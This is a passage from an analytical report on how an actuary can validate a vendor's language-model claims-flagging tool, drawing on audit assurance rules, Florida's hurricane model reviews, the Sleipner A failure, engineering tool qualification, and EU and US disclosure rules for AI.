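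The auditor's report also lists the controls that customers must run themselves. A payroll processor assumes that its customers send the right hours and review the totals. The claims vendor might assume that customers compare the number of files sent with the number of answers returned and read a sample of the flags. Where the vendor's objectives depend on these checks, the auditor's opinion holds only for customers who carry them out, so it would not hold for an actuary who files the report away and reads no claim notes.

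### What a report on a foundation model would need

AI companies commonly offer their customers a SOC 2 report as assurance. It always covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Security matters to an insurer that sends medical details to an outside company, but a supplier could have a clean security report and a model that flags every note containing the word "lawyer". Processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is closest to the actuary's concern. But it is optional, and an auditor could confirm that every file got an answer without judging whether the answers were right.

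For the reserve, a useful report would cover other things:

- which model answered each request, at what numerical precision, behind which content filter and with which hidden instructions
- every change during the period, who approved it, and how the answers to a fixed set of files differed before and after
- how quickly the company notified customers of changes and faults
- error rates on the customers' actual task, with false alarms and missed lawsuits counted separately, and who decided the right answers

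Auditors already know how to test records of versions, approvals and notices, because these resemble any software company's change controls. Error rates are harder to test. An auditor can confirm that the vendor measured them as described, but someone who understands injury claims has to judge which flags were wrong. Only the vendor could sensibly report these rates, since the developer doesn't know that anyone is using its model on claim files.

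The PCAOB's rule allows a regulator or a group of customers, as well as the supplier, to set the control objectives for such a report. A professional body or a few large insurers could therefore write one set of objectives for language models, and any audit firm could test a vendor against it. That may be the easiest improvement to make, because it needs no new law and no new kind of inspector.

The chain of suppliers is a bigger obstacle. The claims vendor depends on the developer much as the insurer's accounts depend on the vendor. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18* covers service organisations that use other service organisations. In practice, the vendor's auditor can either test the developer's controls too or leave them out and say so in the report. Leaving them out is much easier when the developer is one of the world's largest AI companies and the vendor is one of its thousands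 of customers. The report on the claims tool would then not cover the foundation model. The developer may have its own assurance report, but the PCAOB's sample wording restricts such reports to the supplier's management, its customers and their auditors. The actuary is the vendor's customer, not the developer's, and may have no right to see it.

### Naming the other firm in public

An auditor can openly give up responsibility for part of an audit only when another audit firm has examined a subsidiary or other business unit. The PCAOB's *AS 1206* requires the lead auditor to tell the other firm in writing that it plans to divide responsibility, and to get written confirmation that the firm is independent and licensed. The other firm must state that it worked to PCAOB standards, and must be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial role. The lead auditor must establish that the other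 firm knows the relevant accounting and securities rules, and must still ensure that someone tests how the subsidiary's figures flow into the group's accounts.

The published report then names the other firm and gives the size of the part it audited, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenues. In the PCAOB's sample wording, the lead auditor's opinion on that part is based solely on the other firm's report. If the conditions aren't met, the lead auditor can audit the subsidiary itself, qualify or withhold its opinion, or resign.

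This rule replaced the PCAOB's *AS 1205*, under which naming the other auditor also indicated divided responsibility and did not qualify the opinion. The new rule applies to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents US audit firms. When the PCAOB adopted the rule, CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reported the board's view that auditors do not often divide responsibility.

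The American rule lets a group auditor's report refer to another firm's work on a subsidiary, but most other countries don't allow this. International Standard on Auditing 600 forbids the reference unless law or regulation requires it, and the group auditor is solely responsible. The case for the international rule is that shareholders get one opinion with one firm behind it, and they can't judge the other firm anyway. The American rule makes it clearer who audited what. It is tolerable because the other firm can be held responsible as the group auditor would be. Regulators can inspect it, investors can sue it, and it has signed its own opinion on the same kind of accounts.

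None of that is true of a model's developer, or of the claims vendor. If an actuary wrote that the part of the reserve that depends on the flags rests solely on the vendor's work, that would copy the auditors' sentence without the conditions that make it fair. The vendor has given no opinion on the reserve, follows no actuarial standards and has no licence to lose. Dividing responsibility could work only if the vendor employed a qualified actuary who signed an opinion on the flags for this use. The auditors' practice of stating the size of the share is still worth copying. Here the flags account for $48 million of the $248 million reserve, or about 19%.

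### Florida's hurricane commission

In all the arrangements above, private parties hire the inspector, but Florida set up a public one. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a 12-member panel that reviews hurricane models. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), an insurer filing residential property rates must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. One stated aim was to resolve conflicts among actuaries about the models.

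Modelling companies would not reveal their methods at public meetings with competitors in the audience. According to a Florida Senate legislative analysis, if a model's internal information became public, others could replicate the model and the vendor would lose its entire value. AI developers make much the same argument about weights and training data. Florida exempted these trade secrets from its public-records and open-meetings laws, and the companies agreed to show everything.

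The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology describes the process in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). A company first submits a long document showing how its model meets each standard, with expected losses by ZIP code, simulated losses from past hurricanes, and tests of how the results respond to changes in the inputs. Experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing then visit the company. They read code and data, including insurance claims, and supervise live runs of the model so that the company can't retune it to produce good-looking results. Staff seal any notes containing trade secrets in an envelope until a closed meeting of the commission.

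The visiting experts verify facts and make observations but give no opinion on whether the model is appropriate. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology decides that in a public roll-call vote. It publishes the standards, the experts' reports and the final submissions. In the commission's 2025 report on a model from Florida International University, the team had to explain every change since its first submission and the reason for it, and supply the cell-by-cell differences in each revised form. The commission's 2025 report on the private company Impact Forecasting contains the same demands. Six models passed under the 2023 standards.

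A model that passes is "accurate" only in the commission's sense of meeting its standards, and the commission notes that a model cannot be expected to match known facts exactly. The commission's members are immune from lawsuits over their decisions, so an insurer has no claim against them if a model they permitted it to use turns out to be badly wrong.

Acceptance covers one version of a model. If a company discovers any difference between the version the commission accepted and the version its clients use, it has to report this without delay, and the consequences depend on how much the results move:

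| Effect of the difference | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| No change in expected losses for any ZIP code | The company documents the difference, and acceptance continues |
| Some change, but no more than 1% in any ZIP code | The company has 14 days to correct the model, or the commission suspends acceptance |
| A change of more than 1% in any ZIP code | The commission suspends acceptance at once, and withdraws it if the company hasn't corrected the model within 60 days |

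(The commission applies similar limits to its estimates of extreme losses.)

Such a body is hard to staff. In November 2025 five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those reserved for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems, so it depended heavily on the visiting experts, who work under contract.

A new standard for hurricane models requires companies to document their policy on using AI, whether the AI models they use are in-house, proprietary or open source, and how those models were trained and evaluated. A hurricane modeller that uses a closed language model will probably struggle to describe how that model was trained, for the same reason the actuary does.

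### Other regulators

Florida's commission reviews only hurricane and flood models, and only for Florida. In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafted a framework for outside data and model vendors that would cover more models. But Florida's experts examine a hurricane model before any insurer can use it, whereas the framework would give regulators a right of access that helps mainly once they have a reason to look. The proposal was still with a working group in 2026. The association coordinates state regulators and can't legislate, so even a finished framework would bind vendors only in states that adopted it.

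Audit and actuarial regulators have mostly written guidance for professionals and firms, and have not inspected the models. FM magazine's *FRC issues AI guidance; IAASB increases commitment to technology* reports that in 2024 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) revised its guidance on actuarial models, with examples about bias, understanding, governance and stability in AI and machine learning. The same year, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board adopted a position on technology and began looking for gaps in its standards. In June 2025 the FRC published guidance on AI in audits and a review which found that the six largest UK audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. A small actuarial practice is unlikely to know whether its tools help if those firms don't.

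### Models that change every month

Florida's process for approving hurricane models is too slow for language models. Companies seeking review under the 2025 standards had to notify the commission by 1 November 2026, and it will vote between May and July 2027. A vendor that updated its product monthly would have released at least six new versions by then. The hourly monitoring described earlier suggests that few services change silently that often, but vendors also openly switch to newer models and rewrite their instructions. The delay is acceptable for hurricane models because they have one purpose and the commission revises its standards only every two years.

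Florida's rule on differences could carry over without the rest of the process. The vendor would run a fixed set of claim files through the model before and after every change and report the difference to customers. If the actuary applied a 1% limit to the whole reserve, the limit would be $2.48 million, or a net change of 62 flags among the 10,000 claims. The test set would have to be large, because in a set of 500 files that limit would be about three flags, too few to tell apart from the ordinary variation in a language model's answers. At the $0.50 to $5 a claim that Lieberthal and colleagues reported for their prototype, running all 10,000 files again would cost $5,000 to $50,000, which is little next to $2.48 million. Counting only the net change would be a mistake, because 100 new flags and 100 dropped ones would leave the reserve the same even though the model had flagged 200 claims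 differently.

Assurance reports are better suited to frequent change, because the auditor samples releases to test how the vendor makes changes and does not have to approve each version. But a vendor can follow good procedures and still release a version that misreads notes about lawyers. The claims lawyer's review addresses this because the lawyer reads answers from the version the actuary used, and the actuary can commission a new review for each reserve.

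Divided responsibility doesn't carry over to work that relies on foundation models, because nobody upstream has signed anything that a reader could hold them to. That would be true even if the model never changed again. An actuary can realistically ask for an assurance report with control objectives that suit the work, and pay someone qualified to read a sample each time. The actuary would still be responsible for the whole $248 million, but would have better grounds for signing.

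## Proving a tool fit for one use

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform, Sleipner A, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Its design had passed reviews by the builder, the client, and an outside engineering firm. The 22 people on board escaped in the 18 minutes before it sank. The loss came to about $700 million.

The base of the Sleipner A platform was a cluster of 24 tall concrete cells. The small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, filled with seawater as crews lowered the base. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had already completed eleven bases of this type, but one tricell wall gave way under about 65 metres of water. According to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000), the wall should have held to 105 metres to have the intended safety margin.

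The engineers had calculated the forces with NASTRAN, a well-known program for finite element analysis. This method divides a structure into small blocks, calculates the forces at their corners and estimates everything in between, so the results depend on how the engineer draws the blocks. The Sleipner team used four blocks across the tricell wall, when about six would have been right, and some were skewed. As a result, the program underestimated the shear, the force that tends to slice a wall off at its supports. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, puts the shortfall at 43%, NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) at 45%, and a summary of the investigation by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF at 47%. A second calculation, based on the building code of the time, overestimated the wall's strength and predicted it would hold to 120 metres.

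A hand check of the shear takes a few lines. Under 65 metres of water, each square metre of wall carries about 65 tonnes. In the simplified model used by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the wall is 5 metres wide, so the load is 325 tonnes for every metre of height. The two end supports share it equally, so the shear at each is about 160 tonnes. A program that is 45% too low would show about 90 tonnes. When NAFEMS reran the problem, the program's accuracy depended on which output was used. Its corner forces matched the hand result exactly, but calculating the shear from its stress values, a common practice, gave a force in the wrong direction when the blocks were large.

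Apparently nobody did the calculation. The software checked several thousand locations against several hundred combinations of loads and flagged the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not flag the ends of the tricell walls. An actuary who reads only the flagged files would likewise miss errors in the rest.

Wackers, who interviewed the designers years later, argues that there was "no error" at the time. An outside reviewer did question the misshapen blocks, but the team left them in because their angles were 13 and 26 degrees off square and a handbook accepted up to 45. Wackers makes a good case that each decision looked reasonable to competent people. This explains why the reviews let the design through, but it doesn't explain away the 160 tonnes. For the replacement platform, the engineers went back to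 hand methods from the slide-rule era and designed the whole structure before the corrected computer results arrived.

Nobody was prosecuted, since the police found no evidence of criminal negligence. According to Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, insurers had paid out 2.3 billion Norwegian kroner. Lawyers decided early on to exempt the subcontractors and direct the civil claim at Norwegian Contractors, whose owner, Aker, was the only company that could have paid such a sum. Aker and Norwegian Contractors settled the claim for 340 million, and Aker paid another 45 million over the delays, both times without admitting liability. Both payments came from companies that had used the software, and no court ruled on who was at fault.

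### Responsible charge

In the United States, engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active engagement from conception to completion, with the engineer making the decisions or supervising those who do. Reviewing drawings after someone else has finished them doesn't count.

The society's ethics board applied the rule to AI in NSPE Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and a newly released one to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local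 regulations required.

The board did not object to the use of AI as such. It approved of the engineer's checking of the report, but disapproved of the engineer putting the client's confidential information into an open tool without permission and leaving out technical citations. It ruled that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It compared the tool to an intern, whose supervisor sets the limits of the task beforehand and challenges the result afterwards.

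The ruling is awkward in two places. The engineer checked the report only after the AI had drafted it, which looks much like the after-the-fact review that the definition excludes. The board may have been right to accept this, because the engineer knew the site and had gathered the material, but then the report differs from the plans more in how thoroughly the engineer checked it than in how involved the engineer was. The board also treats AI as a contributor that deserves credit, yet concludes that the engineer had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it. An American actuary in the same position would have to disclose relying on a model they couldn't fully understand.

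Under *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board, licensees remain completely responsible however much AI they use, and must keep records, including data inputs and outputs, that show they were in charge of the work. Training slides from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), list "full professional knowledge of and control over work" among the requirements. This rule concerns knowledge of the work, not full knowledge of a language model, which no engineer has. Engineers who seal bridge designs have never had to read the source code of their structural software, but they do need some reason to trust it for the bridge in question.

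### How much proof a tool needs

Engineers in several safety-critical industries have formal procedures, known as tool qualification, for showing that a tool is fit for one particular use rather than good in general. They consider what could go wrong if the tool made a mistake in that use, and they require stronger evidence when the consequences would be more serious.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, a company rates each software tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if the company can argue that an error in the tool could not put a fault into the car or hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that its process would prevent or catch the error, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* sets out. A tool rated TI1 or TD1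 gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification. For other tools, TD2 leads to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3, which requires the most evidence.

A company can supply that evidence in four ways: a documented record of successful use, an evaluation of how the toolmaker develops the tool, tests of the tool against its requirements, or proof that the toolmaker followed a safety standard. For functions whose failure could kill people, such as steering, the standard favours the last two. *Tool Qualification*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, makes the company that uses the tool responsible for qualifying it, which makes sense because only that company knows what checks come after the tool. *Tool Classification*, by the toolmaker Reactive Systems, rates the company's own testing software TCL3 for most uses, which is about the safest assumption for a vendor that can't see its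 customers' processes.

Adding a check elsewhere is often the easiest way to reduce the burden. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that an automotive company used to develop software, taking two days per tool on average. At first, 11 of the tools needed qualification. The company then added simple countermeasures, such as having someone inspect the log of commands sent to the compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Ten of the 11 dropped to TCL1, the level that requires no qualification. Some of the team work for a firm that develops software for this kind of analysis, so their estimated savings deserve some caution, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A compiler error usually makes the compiled program fail a test, but it may go unnoticed if the same compiler also garbled the test. Running the tests once with a different compiler is therefore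 a good idea, provided the two don't share components.

DO-330 sets five levels of tool qualification for aircraft software. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* says the purpose is to ensure that a tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. A tool whose output flies on the aircraft, such as a code generator, needs the most evidence because it could insert an error. At the top level, for software whose failure could bring the aircraft down, the tool's maker has to develop it about as rigorously as the flight software itself. A tool that only checks other work is qualified at a lower level because it could miss an error but can't create one.

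In aviation, a tool doesn't need qualification if people verify all of its output, but partial checks count for less than in the car industry. Slotosch and colleagues point out that aviation's tool qualification levels don't depend on the chance of catching the tool's errors elsewhere in the process.

American nuclear plants use some parts and programs that their makers designed for ordinary customers. A plant, or a specialist firm acting for it, can accept such an item for a safety function through a process called commercial-grade dedication. The buyer identifies the item's critical characteristics, which are the properties it must have to do that one job, and verifies each of them. For a structural analysis program, one critical characteristic might be calculating correct shear forces in thick concrete walls, and the buyer could verify it by running the program on walls with known answers.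 The buyer can also inspect the supplier's controls, witness tests at the supplier's premises, or examine the item's past performance, though a good record is not normally enough by itself. A program dedicated for analyzing walls would need separate evidence before it could be used for pipes.

Federal rules also require suppliers of safety components to evaluate defects and report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission those that could create a substantial safety hazard. The maker of an ordinary pump or program, which may not know that a nuclear plant bought it, doesn't take on this duty by selling it; the duty falls on whoever dedicates the item. An actuarial firm under such a rule would itself have to report dangerous faults in the claims tool, but would still depend on the vendor to learn of most of them.

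### Rating the claims tool

The car industry's method is easy to apply to the claims tool. The tool impact is TI2, since a wrong flag changes the reserve by $40,000. Detection is harder to rate because the tool can flag a claim that won't go to court or miss one that will. Slotosch and colleagues give a tool the level of its worst undetected error, so a good check on false alarms alone isn't enough.

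The table below assumes that reading a file takes ten minutes and that a word search for terms such as "attorney" or "court" turns up 600 unflagged files worth reading.

| Checks on the tool's output | Reading time | False alarms | Missed lawsuits | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the total reserve with last year's | None | TD3 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Read all 1,200 flagged files | 200 hours | TD1 | TD3 | TCL3 |
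| Read the flagged files and the 600 from the word search | 300 hours | TD1 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Read all 10,000 files | About 1,670 hours | TD1 | TD1 | TCL1 |

Human review of every flag leaves the tool at the same level as almost no review, and it can make the reserve less accurate. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 200 claims and misses 200 lawsuits. The errors cancel out, and the reserve of $248 million is about right. If a reviewer removes the 200 false alarms but never looks at the unflagged files, the reserve falls to $240 million, which is $8 million too low. The claims tool errs towards flagging, so it probably misses fewer than 200 lawsuits, but the actuary can't know that without checking the unflagged files.

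The last row gets the best rating, but it requires somebody to read all 10,000 files, which makes the tool unnecessary. The third row looks like the sensible choice, though its ratings are still judgements and the word search would miss a claimant who "intends to take this further". The TD1 ratings for false alarms may also be too generous, because a reviewer who sees "likely lawsuit" at the top of a file may read the notes with that in mind. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warn of both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. It would be better to mix in some unflagged files and hide the labels.

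ISO 26262 also requires stronger evidence for more dangerous functions, and in cars the danger is injury or death. The actuary would have to measure the danger in money. A tool that affects $48 million of a $248 million reserve should need much stronger proof than one that affects $200,000, even if both are rated TCL3.

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose a rating system for language models. It combines four levels of autonomy, from assisting a person to acting without oversight, with three levels of impact. Without review, the claims tool would be rated fully automated and probably high risk. If a person confirms every flag, its autonomy falls to the second-lowest level, "guided". That rating is too lenient, because the tool also decides which files not to flag, and nobody confirms those decisions. The car standard handles this case better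 because it requires the user to list each possible error.

The aviation test adds the useful question of what the tool replaces. It replaces people reading files, so it needs to be about as good as they are. Two experienced claims lawyers reading the same notes would disagree on some of them, so the actuary shouldn't expect the model to agree with the lawyers more often than they agree with each other.

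### Where language models don't fit

Adjusters can write anything in a note, including "clmt's brother in law is atty, will call back". Compilers, by contrast, accept only text that follows a published grammar, and the blocks in the Sleipner model had angles that an engineer could measure and compare with a handbook. Otten and colleagues describe "prompt brittleness", where small changes in wording cause large changes in the output, so a tool that handles 50 test notes correctly may still fail on the next one. They also note that most existing benchmarks don't match engineering tasks. ISO 26262 allows a company to restrict a tool's inputs to those it has tested, and an insurer could do this by giving adjusters a form with the options "no lawyer", "considering a lawyer" and "has a lawyer". For new claims, though, the form would record the answer directly, which would remove much of the reason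 to buy the model.

Engineers most readily object that AI tools give variable answers. In the presentation *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, points out that AI results are probabilistic while qualification processes expect predictable tools. He also asks whether anyone can evaluate the number of false positives and false negatives, and concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the standards change.

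Variation between runs is a weaker objection to qualifying a tool than it seems. NASTRAN would have given the Sleipner engineers the same wrong answer every time they ran it. A tool that labels 2% of files differently on a second run can still be more accurate than one that is consistently wrong about a whole class of notes, and running the files twice shows how much the labels vary. Qualification does take more testing when output varies, because one correct answer to a test case doesn't show that the tool will get that case right every time.

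A more serious difficulty is that nobody can list a language model's faults. Compiler makers publish known bugs, often with the conditions that trigger them, so careful users can avoid those conditions. A record of past use doesn't make up for the missing list. A car company learns of a compiler fault within days, when a test fails, but if a model misreads a claim note, the error may go unnoticed until the claim closes. By then the vendor has probably replaced the model, and since qualification covers only one version of a tool, the record doesn't apply to the new one.

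### Qualifying the process around the model

Engineers who use language models in safety-critical work mostly accept these objections and try to prove the fitness of something other than the model alone. The consultancy LHP advises car companies to treat the whole AI workflow, including the checks, as the tool, to rate it under ISO 26262, and not to assume that it will reach TCL1. Qt's *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* describes a stricter division. Axivion searches car software for faults, and its analysis engine contains no AI, so it can still be qualified. A language model only explains the findings and suggests fixes. Qt sells the product, but its view that current generative models can't meet the qualification standards is close to Charrier's.

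Research groups have gone further and let the model write the code. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes using a language model to write functions for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The team checked the code with ordinary analysis software and monitored how it behaved once integrated. The functions kept a safe distance and stayed within the acceleration limits, even in simulated emergencies. This was one case study, and the team still wanted mathematical proofs of correctness and tests on real roads. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, Petrovic (2026) reports a tool chain that turns a few initial specifications into running code and generates the test cases along the way. His group validated it on a complete vehicle test bench, with both simulated and real hardware. Because the same tool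 chain generates the code and the tests, a misread requirement could end up in both, a risk that Slotosch and colleagues saw in compilers.

The standards are also starting to change. Slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, mention a draft ISO standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Aviation bodies planned to publish an AI standard, ED-324, by the end of 2026. These standards should make it clearer what evidence an assessor will accept, but any checks missing for a particular use will still have to be done.

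Cruise-control code is easy to check because anyone can run it. If the model wrote it badly, the simulated car gets too close to the one in front, and the engineer knows within minutes. A wrong "likely lawsuit" label has no such visible effect. The actuary can borrow part of the engineers' approach by having the model return, with each flag, the sentence in the notes that supports it. An ordinary program can confirm that the sentence is in the file, and a person can read 1,200 sentences in a day or so instead of spending 200 hours on whole files. The reader would quickly notice a false alarm based on a sentence like "Claimant thinking about talking to a lawyer". This check would catch most of the $8 million of false alarms, but unflagged files come with no sentence to read, so the actuary would still need the word search, or something better, to look for missed lawsuits.

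## What developers tell the professionals who use their models

An actuary who wants to show that the claims tool is fit for reserving has to start with what its suppliers publish about it. The vendor might supply an accuracy figure, but even an honestly reported figure could mislead, as hospitals found with a tool that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days.

### A sepsis score in Michigan

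Epic Systems sells patient record software to many American hospitals. Its sepsis tool gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic developed the tool using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

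In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. An alarm set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, would have gone off in 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred in 843 of those stays, about one in eight. The alarm would have missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total.

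Part of the gap arises because Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Epic objected that a hospital has to tune the tool to its own patients before relying on it. That may be right, and Michigan is only one hospital system, but it would also mean that the "0.76 to 0.83" doctors read was a figure for other hospitals' patients.

The same could easily happen with lawsuits. Suppose the claims vendor reports that its tool is 90% accurate. If the vendor counted every claim with a lawyer's letter on file as a lawsuit, the figure is a poor guide to how well the tool predicts which claims reach court, and the actuary's $60,000 average comes only from those. If about 1,000 of the 10,000 claims go to court, a tool that never flagged anything would also be 90% accurate. The actuary needs to know what the vendor counted as a lawsuit, whose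 claims it tested the tool on and from which years, and needs separate counts of false alarms and missed lawsuits.

### A federal label for hospital software

For a short time, American hospitals had a right to this kind of information. Starting in January 2025, a federal rule required certified health record software to show users 31 facts, known as source attributes, about any predictive tool it offered. These include who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, what data it learned from, how its makers validated it and how well it performs. The rule also required the software's developers to manage the tool's risks.

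The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, then proposed to repeal this part of it. In its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC planned to cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and "fully remove" the AI model card requirements. The final rule, published on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria but kept the repeal of the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The model card requirements and the duty to manage the tools' risks both end on 28 December 2026.

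ONC's main reason for the removal was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. It added that compliance costs discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the model cards were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee these tools.

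The commenters have the better argument. Few shareholders read the assurance report on a company's payroll processor, but the company's auditor does. Similarly, a doctor on a night shift has no time to study validation data and has to trust that somebody at the hospital did. FDA device review is only a partial substitute, because it doesn't cover many of the tools inside record software. From 28 December, a hospital will get these facts only if its purchase contract requires them. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital probably can't.

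Even a label that people read has limits. Medicare has been running a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved 22 of every 38 that it had not, which raised the total to 84%. The public learned this from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests. A label could have disclosed that incentive in advance, but people had to review the decisions to find out how often they were wrong.

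### What European law gives the vendor

The EU's AI Act gives more rights to information, mostly to the companies that build products. If the insurer and the actuary's firm were in Dublin, the Act would treat the actuary's firm as the "deployer" of the claims tool and the vendor as its "provider", because the vendor developed the tool and sells it under its own name.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to any provider who intends to build the model into a system. The documentation must be good enough for the provider to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum length of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Test results and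 error rates are not on the list. The developer may protect its trade secrets. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act's stronger duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In insurance, the list covers assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health policies, but not reserving for injury claims.

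| Duty | Who owes it to whom | In force in December 2026? | Use to the actuary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation of the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Developer to vendor | Yes, since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 | Only if the vendor passes it on |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Developer to the public | Yes, with the same exception | Slight |
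| Instructions for use, with accuracy figures (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system to deployer | No | None, since the tool isn't high-risk |
| Written agreement on information and technical access (Article 25) | Component supplier and provider of a high-risk system, to each other | No | None, for the same reason |

The last two duties would come closest to what an actuary needs, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The European Commission has been able to fine developers who ignore Article 53 since August 2026.

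Article 25 can also make a professional firm the legal provider of a high-risk system. This happens if the firm puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the actuary's firm started using the claims tool to price health cover for individuals, it would take on the provider's full duties, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The vendor would then have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not put its product to high-risk uses. A careful vendor will include that statement in its terms, which would leave the firm with the provider's duties but without a right to the information.

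Something similar can happen without any change of purpose. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, using another company's language model without further training. The firm that builds the tool is responsible for the tool's compliance, but the model's developer holds the evidence the firm needs about the model. The deployer then struggles to supervise a system that its supplier can't fully document.

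Retraining the model rarely shifts responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a downstream company generally becomes the provider of the *model* only if modifying it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A vendor that tunes a language model on a few thousand old claims uses a tiny fraction of that.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form that marks the items meant for downstream companies. Signatories also promise to answer those companies' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, and to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused,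 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The 14-day promise could help the actuary more than anything in Annex XII, because the vendor can use it to ask a specific question, such as how the model treats statements of intention. But the actuary's firm has no such right, so it depends on the vendor to ask, and what the vendor learns may be confidential.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure duties can solve the problem when so many companies share the work. They argue that AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, widen the gaps in knowledge between developer, provider and deployer. The claims tool labels one file at a time, so it is a fairly easy case. If the vendor also let it search court records and phone logs, its answers would depend on whatever it found there, and the actuary would learn even less from a document the developer wrote at release.

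### How much developers publish

Developers can go beyond what the law requires them to disclose, and Wan and colleagues measured how much they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, giving one point for each listed fact they disclose about how they built the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score fell to about 41 in 2025, under criteria that had changed since 2024, and was close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

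Scores vary widely among developers that release model weights. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release the weights of their main models, average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, score in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one.

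Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged with the team scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into paperwork. It also counts whether a fact is public, not whether it is useful. A company can earn points by disclosing how much energy its training used, but the actuary would learn nothing about lawsuits from that. A high score is still a reasonable sign that someone at the company will answer questions.

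### One system card and the four points

Most large developers publish a system card, a long document about the model's tests and risks, with each major model. Suppose the claims product ran on GPT-5 when the actuary set the reserve at the end of 2025. The actuary could have checked the *GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published that August, against the four points about models built by others in section 3.4 of actuarial Standard 56.

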